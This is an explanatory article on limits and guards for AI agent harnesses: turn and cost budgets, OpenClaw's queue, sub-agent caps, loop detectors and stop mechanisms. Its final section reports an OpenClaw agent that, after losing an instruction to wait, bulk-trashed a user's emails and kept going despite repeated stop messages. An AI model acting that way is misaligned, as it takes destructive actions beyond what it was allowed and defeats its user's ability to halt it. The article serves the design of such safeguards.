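In ordinary coding runs, turn limits and cost limits restrict much the same thing, although a cost limit seems more direct for an operator who mainly cares about the bill. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 published runs from two harnesses and two models. They found that the number of turns explained 84 per cent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4 per cent.

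Cost rose roughly with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The total input an agent reads grows with nearly the square of the turns in a long run, but the power for cost was well below 2 because Kumar and Pandey assumed almost perfect caching. Some link between turns and cost is inevitable, because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs. The result doesn't show that an agent could skip turns and still succeed.

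Gao and Peng measured their savings with caching switched off. In the runs that Kumar and Pandey analysed, ignoring the cache overstated costs about sevenfold on average. With caching, the $35 that Claude's limit saved for each lost solution might be only a few dollars, which further weakens the case for a strict limit as a way to save money.

*CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete by improving programs over several rounds, gave each model 30 turns and $1 per round and let it see how much of each it had used. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the cost limit. The cost limit was partly meant to discourage models from dumping whole files into the context, which is a good reason to keep such a limit even if models rarely reach it.

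Time limits tend to be looser still. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) limited sessions with the coding agent Claude Code to 80 turns, set no turn limit for Codex, and let both run for up to two hours. The median session lasted between 3 and 12 minutes for all but one of the models tested, so a stuck Codex session could have run for at least ten times as long as a typical one.

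### What happens at the limit

When a run reaches its limit, the harness can discard the work, submit what exists, ask for a summary or refer the decision to a person. This choice can matter more than the number of turns allowed.

In Gao and Peng's harness, the model had to declare the task done to save its patch, so a run that reached the limit first normally ended with nothing. Yang, Xue and colleagues applied the 75th-percentile limit, without reminders, to their own recorded Qwen runs. It saved 13 to 21 per cent of the cost. If the harness discarded the patch at the limit, the solve rate fell by 8 to 16 points. If it submitted the current patch instead, the loss was at most 4.3 points for the same saving. (They later corrected the scoring method behind these figures, so small differences between them may not hold.)

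In 2024, SWE-agent already submitted whatever edits existed when its budget ran out. For code, this is usually the better choice, because tests or a reviewer can still reject a bad patch. Someone needs to label the patch as unfinished, since a reviewer may otherwise assume that the agent had finished.

The operator of the invoice agent from the earlier example needs a list of the reminders it sent and the customers it hasn't reached, since there is no patch to submit or discard. The harness could reserve a final model call, without tools, for a summary, but the harness's own record of completed tool calls is a better source than a summary written by the model.

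The harness can also save the run's state, pause and ask a person whether to continue. Waiting uses no tokens, and the person can weigh the value of the task against the cost of another 20 turns. This works only if someone will answer and has enough information to decide. If they approve every request, the limit has no effect. If nobody replies, the run should stay stopped.

### Limits per run and per task

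As in the earlier evaluator example, a turn limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a program that restarts the agent whenever it fails can push the total number of turns past that limit.

Even a few restarts can take a task well past its turn limit. Gao and Peng allowed up to three attempts when the agent produced no patch, so Claude could have used 132 turns on one task despite its limit of 44. Their reported totals may not include all of these attempts. Under the strictest limit, Gemini produced no patch for 63 tasks, which would mean 189 attempts at three per task. The reported total of 1,749 turns would allow only about nine turns per attempt, even if the other 37 tasks had used none.

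Without a limit, Gemini averaged 39 turns per task, so its 25th percentile was presumably well above nine. Either many of the extra attempts didn't happen, or the totals leave them out, in which case the limits saved less than reported.

A second limit on the whole task closes this gap. *SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests coding assistants in long conversations with a simulated user, limits the assistant to 250 commands after each user message and ends the session after three user messages per subtask. A session with five subtasks can therefore use at most 15 × 250 = 3,750 commands, which is a high limit but one the operator can calculate in advance.

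The harness should store the count for the whole task in a file or database under the task's name, and every attempt should add to it. If the harness keeps the count only in the memory of the current run, a crash or restart resets it to zero. It should track money and time across attempts in the same way. Restarting after a temporary fault outside the agent is reasonable, but the number of restarts needs a maximum too. In the robotics study, the software retried a session after the model provider had refused it for exceeding a usage limit, but for at least part of the study it made no more than four attempts.

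### Choosing a limit and revising it

A limit at the 75th percentile of earlier runs will stop about a quarter of similar runs unless the agent changes its behaviour. That may suit an operator who wants to save money, but it is much too strict as a backstop against runaway loops. Claude's limit of 64 turns, for instance, was shorter than 12 of its 75 successful runs. A better starting point for a backstop is the length of the longest successful runs, with some room above it.

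The right number also depends on the task. *HarnessPro* (2026) uses written guidance that recommends finishing near 38 tool calls for a standard task from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems. For SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software projects, the figure is 64.

The model matters at least as much. In Guo and colleagues' experiments without EET, mini-SWE-agent averaged about 15 model calls per task with GPT-5-mini and 68 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 500 tasks. DeepSeek solved 66.4 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5-mini solved 55.6 per cent. A limit of 40 calls would have been generous for GPT-5-mini but would have cut off the average DeepSeek run well before it finished. The harness also matters. Qwen3.6-27B took about 51 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 93 in a newer version of SWE-agent.

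Limits that suited older models can therefore end runs too early after an upgrade. In 2024, SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, so a limit of 30 would have looked ample. By 2025, five leading agents needed a median of 41 to 58 turns on SWE-bench Verified, according to Gao and Peng, and some runs took more than 175. Kumar and Pandey analysed runs in 2026 and found median lengths of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and harness. The tasks and counting methods differ, but a 30-turn limit would have ended most of these later runs before they finished.

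Newer models don't always need more turns. In the robotics study, GPT-6 Sol improved its score by 20 points in sessions of about three minutes, while DeepSeek V4 took the most turns and gained 6 points. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that raising the limit beyond about 140 turns brought little benefit for a small, 8-billion-parameter model, since most of its runs had finished or got stuck by then.

An operator may not notice that a limit has become too low, because logs can't contain successes that the limit prevented. Published data can have the same gap. The public collection that Kumar and Pandey took their runs from left out every run that reached its maximum, even if the patch worked. An operator can test a higher limit by letting a small sample of runs continue past the usual one, under a fixed budget, and counting how many succeed. The test is worth repeating whenever the model, harness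 or kind of task changes.

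## One run at a time: OpenClaw's command queue

A turn limit applies to a single run, so two runs can each stay within their limits and still ruin each other's work if they are active at the same time. This happens easily with OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, because people instruct it through messaging apps and can send a second message before it has finished handling the first.

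The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a user's account of a year with the agent, describes people talking to it through Telegram and WhatsApp and using it for anything from chatting to controlling their homes. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, changed its memory, automations and security, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The defaults also change quickly, so a number from the documentation is of little use without its date.

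### Two messages, five seconds apart

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice agent runs on OpenClaw and keeps a file of the customers it has reminded and those it should skip. The bookkeeper asks for the reminders, then remembers that a customer called Harding has just paid. Without a guard, each message starts its own run:

| Time | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Starts on "Remind everyone who is overdue" and reads the file, which is empty | |
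| 9:00:05 | Fetches the overdue invoices | Starts on "Skip Harding, they paid today" and reads the file, which is still empty |
| 9:00:10 | Starts emailing twelve customers, including Harding | Saves the file with one line, "skip Harding" |
| 9:00:40 | Saves the file with twelve names, replacing the second run's version | |

Harding gets a reminder for a bill it has paid. The note to skip Harding is gone, so another reminder may follow next week if the payment still isn't in the accounting system.

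The agent's own records are at risk in the same way. An OpenClaw session is a continuing conversation with a stored transcript, and if two runs both add to an old copy of the transcript, one can overwrite the other's entries. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists session state, logs and the input to command-line programs among the resources that runs would compete for without the queue.

If the second run has to wait until 9:00:40, it reads a file with twelve names, adds "skip Harding" and saves all thirteen lines. Nothing gets lost, but Harding has already received the email. Preventing that requires getting the second message to the first run before it emails Harding.

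### One run per session, several sessions at once

OpenClaw's Gateway, which receives messages from all the apps, limits runs in two ways. Each session can have only one active run, which OpenClaw's documentation usually calls a "turn". The run then needs a place in a lane, a queue with a cap on how many runs can be active at once. Runs started by incoming messages share the main lane.

Applying the session limit first keeps a session's waiting messages from taking up places in the main lane. Otherwise, eight messages to one busy session could fill eight places while seven of them waited for the first to finish, which might leave no places for other sessions.

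The main lane's cap was 4 in OpenClaw's *Command queue* as it stood on 31 May 2026, and it was still 4 in OpenClaw's *Command queue* of 9 July. By 11 November the default had become

$$\text{main cap} = \max(8,\ 4p)$$

where p is the number of tasks that the computer's processor can work on in parallel. On a machine where p is 16, the cap is 64, sixteen times what it was in May. Runs spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply, so a computer can probably handle that many. But the formula takes no account of how many runs the operator can afford or keep an eye on, and an operator who never touched the setting could have got a much looser guard with an update. Anyone who wants the old limit can set it by hand.

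Scheduled jobs and helper runs have their own lanes, so a slow background job doesn't delay the reply to a person. A scheduled job uses two lanes, one for the job and one for the agent run inside it. If both shared a lane with a cap of 1, the job would occupy the only place while waiting for the run to start, and neither would finish.

The queue exists only in the memory of one program, so it can't coordinate two copies of OpenClaw on the same data. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes two further guards. A lock on the data directory stops a second Gateway from using it, and each run registers as the transcript's current writer before the model starts to reply. OpenClaw checks that registration every time the run saves to the transcript. If another run has taken over, the save fails, so a run that resumes late can't overwrite newer entries.

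### What to do with a message that arrives mid-run

OpenClaw has four ways to handle a message that arrives while its session is busy. The user can choose one for each session, and the operator can set one for each messaging app.

| Mode | What happens to the message | Effect on the Harding example |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (default) | The model reads it before its next decision | The model can leave Harding out if it hasn't requested the emails yet |
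| Followup | It waits and then gets a run of its own | Harding gets the email, and the second run records the correction |
| Collect | It waits and shares one run with other waiting messages | The same, but one run can handle several corrections |
| Interrupt | The harness aborts the active run and starts one for the newest message | Customers still on the list may get no reminder |

In the example, steering works because the second message arrives while the first run is still fetching invoices. The harness adds the message after the tool's result, and the model reads both before it decides whom to email. If the message had arrived at 9:00:12, the outcome would have depended on how the model had requested the emails. If they go out one after another, the harness can skip the ones that haven't started, but it skips none of the calls in a parallel batch. Steering normally lets running tools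 finish, though a user can click "Send now" in OpenClaw's browser interface to interrupt those that allow it.

Steering avoids a second run, but it only adds the message to the context as text, and the model may misread or ignore it. In a shared conversation, a second person's message can also, by default, steer a run that keeps the permissions of whoever started it. In OpenClaw's example, Bob can influence actions in Alice's run that she has permission for and he doesn't. The operator can turn this off, so that Bob's message waits for a run under his own permissions.

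Collect suits people who write in short bursts, because it can combine six quick messages into one run. By default, it waits until half a second passes without a new message before combining them. On Telegram and Discord, however, each message still gets its own run, so collect works the same way as followup.

Up to 20 messages can wait in each session. When another arrives, OpenClaw by default removes the oldest and keeps a short summary of it for a later run. The operator can instead set it to discard the oldest message without a summary, or to refuse the new one. Refusing new messages would be a poor choice for the bookkeeper, because the latest message is often a correction. The default also carries a risk, because the summary might leave out the words "except Harding". The cap does little to limit cost, since in followup mode twenty waiting messages still lead to twenty runs.

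### Why a cap per parent doesn't limit the total

OpenClaw calls its helper runs sub-agents, and each works in its own session, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*.

In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* described a single lane, shared by all helpers, with a cap of 8. By 25 October, the same document described a separate allowance of 8 for each session that starts helpers. Ten sessions could then run 80 helpers at once, up from 8. A separate default limit of five active helpers per session reduces this to 50, but an operator can allow the full 80 by raising that limit to 8.

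Helpers can also start helpers of their own, and each of those parents gets a fresh allowance. If every session may have c active helpers and the nesting may go d levels deep, the number of helpers below one main session can reach

$$H = c + c^2 + \dots + c^d$$

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives defaults of five helpers per session and five levels. A single conversation could therefore have up to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 helpers below it, some of them perhaps idle while they wait for others. Hardly any task would split up like this, and the computer's memory or the model provider's rate limit would probably stop the growth long before then, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on running out of memory. Cutting the depth to two levels lowers the maximum to 30.

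There was a good reason for the change, since one busy session could fill a shared lane and leave no places for the others. A shared lane can also jam if parents hold their places while waiting for helpers that can't start. OpenClaw could still combine an overall cap with the separate allowances, but it states that the helper caps apply per session or group, "not to total Gateway concurrency". The September version also refused to start new helpers once 50 finished results were stuck waiting for delivery, while the October version only warns, starting at 25.

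Even an overall cap would limit only how many helpers are active at once, as the existing caps on ordinary helpers do. A session that always has five one-minute helpers running starts 300 an hour. A time limit on the parent doesn't help either, since helpers keep running after their parent times out. OpenClaw does limit the total for swarms, which are groups of helpers whose results it collects together. A swarm can run 32 helpers at once but can start only 200 over its lifetime, and the documentation calls the second limit "the runaway-spawn backstop".

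### Bernstein's three limits

Bernstein, which sets a separate turn limit for each agent, is an orchestrator, a program that starts coding agents and gives them tasks. Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes failures including an error loop that starts a new agent on every tick, which is one pass through the orchestrator's main loop. At the default of 30 seconds per tick given in Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, this loop would start 120 new agents an hour.

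Bernstein has three hard limits against such failures:

1. A ceiling on live agents covers the whole run, so it doesn't multiply as OpenClaw's allowances do. If more than 20 per cent of recent tasks have failed, Bernstein lowers the ceiling by one, and it can go down to a single agent. It stops starting agents altogether while the computer is overloaded.
2. A task can have a deadline. Bernstein fails a task that passes it and tells the next agent that time ran out, so that agent doesn't go looking for a bug.
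3. A budget covers the spending of the whole run. Bernstein warns at 80 and 95 per cent, and at 100 per cent it winds down the live agents and ends the run.

Bernstein lowers its concurrency ceiling when tasks fail, which OpenClaw's fixed caps don't do. This is a sensible response to an error loop because it slows the loop down, but even a ceiling of one lets failing agents run one after another indefinitely, and a deadline only ends each attempt. Only the budget limits the total cost, and it is unlimited unless the operator sets an amount.

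The other limits have gaps too. Bernstein checks deadlines once per tick, so a task that blocks the main loop delays the deadline check that should end it. The ceiling responds to failed tasks and processor load, but not to a slow disk or an overloaded remote service.

### What a concurrency guard doesn't catch

A run can delete two hundred emails one after another without breaking any limit on how many runs can be active. OpenClaw's queue would keep other runs in that session waiting until that run finished.

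The queue also doesn't stop two sessions from changing the same thing. If the bookkeeper writes to the agent on WhatsApp and a colleague writes to it on Slack, the two conversations may be separate sessions, and the collision over the reminder file can still happen. A parent and its helper can collide too, because the helper has its own session. Setting the main lane's cap to 1 would make runs that start from messages take turns, but scheduled jobs and helpers would still run alongside them.

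Guarding the file itself works better. The agent could keep its list in a database that rejects any save based on an outdated version, much as OpenClaw does with its transcripts. The second writer, whichever session or lane it came from, would then get an error and have to read the list again.

The queue also can't control work that a run has handed to another service. Suppose the agent uploads five hundred reminders to a mailing service that sends them over the next hour. The run ends within seconds and frees its place in the lane. A second run can then upload the same list, even though the queue is working as intended.

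The queue doesn't remove duplicate requests either. A program that starts a run through OpenClaw's interface can wait for the result, for 30 seconds by default. If the wait times out, the run continues. If the program treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again as a new one, the agent may do the same work twice, one run after the other.

### When a hung run blocks its session

Because OpenClaw allows only one run per session, a run that never finishes blocks every later message in that session. The person waiting may not realize this, because OpenClaw shows a typing indicator as soon as a message joins the queue, in apps that support one. A message stuck behind a hung run therefore looks just like one the agent is answering.

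In one such fault, an OpenClaw session could stay blocked after a model call never returned, for instance because the account's quota ran out partway through. The code then never released the session's lock. OpenClaw looked for abandoned locks by checking whether the program that had taken the lock was still running. That program was the Gateway itself, which was still running, so the check never treated the lock as abandoned. The fix added a check that runs once a minute and releases any lock held for more than five minutes.

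Five minutes is a crude test, because a slow run may need longer. Releasing its lock then lets a second run start next to it, which is the collision that the lock was there to prevent. The more recent documentation tries to tell slow runs from stuck ones. These are the defaults in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* as of 12 October 2026:

| Situation | Default limit | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud model sends nothing | 2 minutes | Aborts the model request |
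| A self-hosted model sends nothing | 5 minutes | Aborts the model request |
| The connection is alive but the reply makes no progress | Twice the limit above | Aborts the model request |
| A session shows no activity | 2 minutes | Logs its condition |
| A run has stalled | 6 minutes | Aborts the run |
| One model has worked on the request for too long | 48 hours | Aborts the attempt and may try another model |

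The abort threshold is six minutes because it must be at least five minutes and at least three times the warning threshold. The last limit restarts for each fallback model, so a run with two fallbacks could last 144 hours. Scheduled jobs have their own timer, which doesn't restart.

The stuck-session check, which works only when diagnostics are on, distinguishes three conditions. A long-running session has made progress recently or is waiting for a model that may just be slow. A stalled session has active work but no recent progress. A stuck session has only the record of a run that no longer exists, so OpenClaw can release it without waiting six minutes. OpenClaw reasonably leaves a run alone while a question to a person is pending, but this means an unanswered question can block a session too.

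A hung run may still be running after it is aborted, so OpenClaw keeps the next run waiting until the old one has cleaned up, even if this blocks the session for longer. If the aborted run hadn't replied yet and its request is in the transcript, OpenClaw tries once to continue. The model then has to work out what the first run completed and finish the rest without repeating it. This is difficult if the run hung while sending an email, because the transcript may not show whether the email was sent. The model would have to check the mail server before trying again.

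These checks detect inactivity, so they do little about a run that is busy with the wrong thing. When a model makes repeated requests without progress, OpenClaw starts a clock that any successful tool call resets, but failed calls don't reset it. An agent that made one pointless but successful call a minute could occupy its session for the full 48 hours and make 2,880 calls, unless a loop detector or a person stopped it first.

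## Detecting an agent that repeats itself: OpenClaw's loop detector

A turn limit counts fifty emails to fifty customers the same as fifty copies of one failing query. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* describes a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It says that step and time budgets have the same limitation, and that a model usually doesn't detect its own loop, so software outside the model has to.

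A loop detector identifies an agent that is repeating itself by comparing its recent tool calls. OpenClaw replaced its detector between July and November 2026. The older version compared both the calls and their results, and was off by default. The newer version ignores results and is on by default.

### The record of recent calls

As of 8 July 2026, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* described a detector that recorded the last 30 tool calls and compared their tool names, arguments (the details the model supplies, such as a customer's address) and results.

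To compare long texts quickly, the harness turns each one into a hash, a short string calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts almost always give different ones, so the harness can compare two 50,000-token error logs by comparing their hashes. But hashes can't show that two texts are similar, because changing a single digit in a log changes the whole hash.

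The detector counted repeats within a single run, so the count started again at zero for each scheduled job. This avoided some false alarms, but a job that made the same failing call five times every half hour would make 240 such calls a day without triggering a warning.

### Patterns and thresholds

| Pattern | Warning | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | 10 | 20, if the results are identical too |
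| Polling without change | 10 | 20 |
| Two calls that alternate without progress | 10 | 20 |
| Calls to a missing tool | | 10 |
| Any lack of progress (general breaker) | | 30 |

OpenClaw gave a warning for identical calls whatever they returned, but blocked them only if their results were also identical. An agent that requested the "next page" of a long document twenty times would therefore get a warning but could keep reading.

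OpenClaw had a separate detector for the tools that agents use to poll background commands, meaning to check repeatedly whether they have finished. It looked for checks that kept returning the same answer. If a healthy job ran for 30 minutes without printing anything and the agent checked it once a minute, OpenClaw would wrongly block the checks after about 20 minutes.

The detector for alternating calls covered loops in which no call matches the one before it. For example, the invoice agent might read its list of customers, try to email the first one, get an error and read the list again.

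A model might call a missing tool by requesting "send_mail" when the tool's name is "send_email". Repeating the request won't help unless somebody adds the tool, so it makes sense that OpenClaw blocked these calls sooner.

The general breaker kept working even if the operator turned off individual detectors. OpenClaw also suggested shortening the record to reduce false alarms, but if the counts came only from that record, a record of 15 calls could never reach the thresholds of 20 and 30.

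### Two traces of the same failure

Suppose the accounting system is down and the invoice agent asks for the overdue invoices every five seconds. In this trace, the detector works:

| Call | Arguments | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable" | None |
| 10 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable" | Warning |
| 11 to 19 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable" | No block yet |
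| 20 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable" | Block |

If the context grows as in the earlier example, the model reads 580,000 tokens in these 20 turns, compared with 2.95 million in a run that continues to a 50-turn limit.

Now suppose that the accounting system includes the time in its error message, and that the model later starts to vary its request:

| Call | Arguments | Result | Response |
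|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable at 09:00:05" | None |
| 10 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable at 09:00:50" | Warning |
| 20 | status = overdue | "Service unavailable at 09:01:40" | No block, because the results differ |
| 21 | status = overdue, limit = 50 | "Service unavailable at 09:01:45" | None |
| 22 | status = overdue, limit = 51 | "Service unavailable at 09:01:50" | None |

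The agent is just as stuck as before, but the time in the message alone prevents the block. Once the model changes the "limit" argument on every call, there is no new repetition to warn about.

### Ignoring details that always change

OpenClaw removed some of these misleading differences before comparing results. For a command the agent ran on the computer, it compared the status, the exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), whether the command timed out, and the output. It ignored how long the command took, its process ID, the session ID and the working directory.

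This doesn't help in the second trace, where the timestamp is part of the output. Removing all timestamps from outputs would be risky because a timestamp is sometimes the only evidence of progress. If an agent is waiting for a backup, for instance, a change from "last backup 08:00" to "last backup 09:00" means the backup has finished.

By July, OpenClaw also removed the message identifier, file identifier and timestamp from the results of sent messages. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* of 25 May didn't mention this step. Without it, two copies of the same email would probably have looked like different results because each had its own identifier. (OpenClaw gives the opposite reason, that removing these details stops different "sent" results from looking identical, but removing differences can only make results look more alike.)

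Even with this change, a threshold of 20 is far too high for email, because a customer could get about twenty copies of a reminder before the detector blocked further calls. An operator could lower the thresholds for a whole agent, but the documented settings had no per-tool thresholds.

### A guard for loops that survive compaction

A repetitive run can end when the context window fills, because the model can't read any more. Compaction removes this accidental limit. Each summary frees space, so the model can repeat the failing call until the window fills again.

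OpenClaw had a separate guard for this case. After OpenClaw compacted an overflowing context and tried again, the guard checked the next three tool calls. If all three had the same tool name, arguments and result, OpenClaw aborted the run.

Unlike the main detector, the guard was on by default, but it could act very late. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and the same starting context and growth as before, the window fills after 96 turns, by which time the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. If each turn adds only 200 tokens, as a short error message might, the agent can make about 950 calls and read about 100 million tokens before the guard becomes active.

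One setting, "enabled", controlled both the detector and the guard. Omitting it left the detector off and the guard on, but setting it to "false" turned both off. OpenClaw's list of default settings showed "enabled: false", so an operator who copied that list into a configuration file without changing any values would have turned off the guard.

OpenClaw's original reason for leaving the main detector off seems to have been fear of false alarms. In February, its *Tool-loop detection* (2026) advised operators to turn the detector on only where needed, because strict settings could block legitimate repeated calls. By May, OpenClaw was recommending it for smaller models and said flagship models rarely needed it, but gave no figures.

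### The simpler guard that replaced it

OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* of 28 November describes a single guard with fixed thresholds. The guard compares each tool call with the previous one, using only the tool name and arguments. The third identical call in a row still runs, but OpenClaw adds a note to the result telling the model to change its approach. At the twentieth, OpenClaw ends the run without executing the call and tells the user which tool the model kept calling.

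A different call or a new message from the user resets the count. For a missing tool, OpenClaw counts calls by name alone, so the model can't avoid the stop by changing the arguments.

The new guard would stop the second trace at call 20, because it doesn't compare the error messages. It also warns the model much earlier. But it can't catch two alternating calls, since each one resets the count for the other. It would also still miss an agent that changed its "limit" argument every time.

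Ignoring results creates new false alarms. The agent that requests the "next page" of a long document now has to stop at the twentieth request, even though it gets new text every time. The note after the third request, with its advice to try something else, is also unhelpful because the model is making progress.

OpenClaw exempts several tools that repeat by design, such as those that wait, take screenshots or check on background commands. A developer who adds a tool can mark all of it as repeatable, or only particular actions, such as "next page". But the guard doesn't limit exempt calls. If a background command hangs and the agent keeps checking it, the new guard ignores the checks, which the older detector would have blocked.

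OpenClaw retired the guard against loops that continue after compaction, along with the other old settings. This probably matters little for loops of identical calls, because another guard, on by default, will usually stop them long before the context window fills.

The notes and stops also limit the two-day run described earlier, in which an agent makes one pointless but successful call a minute. OpenClaw now ends that run after about 20 minutes if the calls are identical and the tool isn't exempt.

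### How other detectors define repetition

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default and reacts much sooner. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector* looks at everything since the user's last message and lists five patterns:

- the same action produces the same result at least four times
- the same action produces an error at least three times
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress
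- two different pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles
- the context window keeps producing errors

The rule about messages covers a failure that OpenClaw's guard can't detect, because an agent that only sends messages makes no tool calls. When OpenHands finds a pattern, it can stop the run, or the developer's code can respond differently.

OpenHands ignores identifiers and timestamps attached to events, but it compares the model's "thought", the reasoning that comes with an action. It could therefore miss some loops. If the model writes "Let me try again" before one query and "The server may be back" before the next, the two actions differ even though the queries are identical.

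OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer choose which inputs to compare. The developer could handle the altered argument in the second trace by telling the detector to ignore "limit". For the invoice agent, the developer could compare only the customer and the invoice number, so a reworded reminder would still count as a repeat. The choice requires some care, because a detector that compared only the customer would treat reminders about three different invoices as repeats.

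OpenRouter stores the count with the conversation, so pausing and resuming a run doesn't reset it. The toolkit also recognizes a repeated call when only the order of its arguments has changed, and detects when a model keeps sending the same invalid request.

| Detector | On by default | First response | Later responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | No | Warning at 10 | Block at 20 |
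| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Yes | Note to the model at 3 | End of run at 20 |
| OpenHands | Yes | Flag at 4, or at 3 for errors | Stop or corrective action |
| OpenRouter | No | Observation at 2 | Block at 3, stop at 6 |

### False alarms and missed loops

The documentation for OpenClaw and OpenHands doesn't include error rates, so it's hard to say whether 4 is a better threshold than 20. The right number depends on how often legitimate work repeats and how much harm a mistaken stop does. An agent that checks a slow job once a minute and keeps getting "still running" could trigger the OpenHands detector after four minutes, while OpenClaw's older detector would have allowed about 20 minutes.

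Repeated tests cause fewer false alarms than one might expect. A coding agent may run the same test command thirty times in an afternoon, but it normally edits a file between runs, and each edit resets the count in OpenClaw's new guard. In a detector that compares results, the runs often don't match anyway, if only because many test programs print how long they took.

An operator can roughly estimate false alarms from OpenClaw's logs, which record every note and every stop. Suppose 100 runs receive a note on the third identical call and 80 of them then finish their tasks. A detector that stopped runs at the third call would have ended all 80. Some may have recovered only because of the note, so the operator can't tell from the logs how many would have succeeded without it. The result would still support warning the model before stopping it.

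Missed loops are harder to count because they leave no entry in the detector's log. The operator has to look at long or expensive runs and check what the agent was doing. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reported in April that a workflow called jsweep kept calling the tool for creating a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) and used 4.64 million tokens per run. GitHub doesn't specify whether the calls were identical, but if each pull request had a different title, a detector that compared all the arguments would have missed the loop.

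GitHub fixed the loop by making the workflow exit after it creates a pull request. A limit like this on a particular action works regardless of the arguments. The invoice agent's harness could allow one reminder per invoice per week, which would stop the second copy of an email rather than the twentieth.

AutoControl detects repeated and alternating actions, and also checks whether the screen or another record of the computer's state ever changes. This lets it catch calls that vary but achieve nothing, such as clicks on twenty different parts of a frozen window. Like comparing results, this check can miss a stuck agent if something irrelevant keeps changing, such as a clock in the corner of the screen that could make every screenshot different.

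A harness could also use a second model to check whether the agent is making progress. That model might recognize twenty differently worded searches as one failed idea, which a hash can't do. But it would require extra model calls and could mistake a slow investigation for a loop.

None of these checks would catch the invoice agent that misread 03/04, because its forty mistaken reminders all differ and look like steady progress.

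## A stop order that failed: the OpenClaw inbox deletion of 2026

When no automatic control ends a bad run, a person has to, and the stop order must reach something that will carry it out. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to go to the computer to end the program.

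### What Yue reported

Yue described the incident on X, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshots on his blog on 23 February. The agent had worked well for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox". She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent lost her original instruction.

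The agent began moving email to the trash in bulk. The comments in its commands included "Nuclear option" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent it four messages, the last of which was "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She ran to her Mac mini, the computer hosting OpenClaw, and killed all the processes, as she later told the agent in an exchange quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

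TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The agent told Yue it was "hundreds", though it had only archived some of them. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore the others.

The agent's weeks of success on a small inbox didn't test whether the instruction would survive compaction. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. Fifty emails then take up 25,000 tokens, so the harness doesn't need to summarize them. But 5,000 emails take up 2.5 million tokens, more than twelve times the window's capacity. A better trial would have forced a compaction and then checked whether the agent still waited for approval.

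### What others inferred

Yue attributed the deletion to compaction, but she left part of it unexplained. Losing the instruction to wait could explain why the agent acted without approval, but not why it trashed so much. A user on X suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She thought she might have missed something but hadn't worked out what.

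The agent's account seems to conflict with Yue's. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But this reply is weak evidence of whether it had retained the instruction, because her question repeated the instruction and the model could have simply agreed.

The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reported that the agent lost the command to stop during compaction. Yue said this only about her original instruction, not about the messages she sent later. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a researcher who overstated the damage, saying on the main stage of Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

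PC Gamer pointed out that Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own, which another user said would have ended the run. It also wondered whether the story was real. These reports all rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, which show that the agent carried on but not how OpenClaw handled her messages.

### Asking the model to stop, and stopping the run

An ordinary message can end a run only if the model reads it and then requests no more tools. If the message is queued, the model may not read it until the run is over. Even a message added to the active run has to wait until the current model call or tool call finishes. If that call is a single command that trashes every old email in a loop, the model can't read the message until the emails are already in the trash. The comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" suggests that Yue's agent may have written such a command, though it could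 also refer to a series of separate calls.

The harness handles an abort without the model. It compares each incoming message with a list of stop commands before the model sees it, and cancels the run if it finds a match. Users of a messaging app can easily confuse an abort with a request for the model to stop, because they type both into the same box.

| Way to stop | Where it acts in the loop | What has to work |
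|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | At the next model call | The model reads it and requests no more tools |
| Abort by the harness | Between steps, or during a call that the harness can cancel | The harness recognizes the order and is still responding |
| Killing the processes | At the harness itself | Somebody can reach the computer, in person or remotely |
| Withdrawing the agent's access | At the mail server or other outside service | The service refuses the agent's next request |

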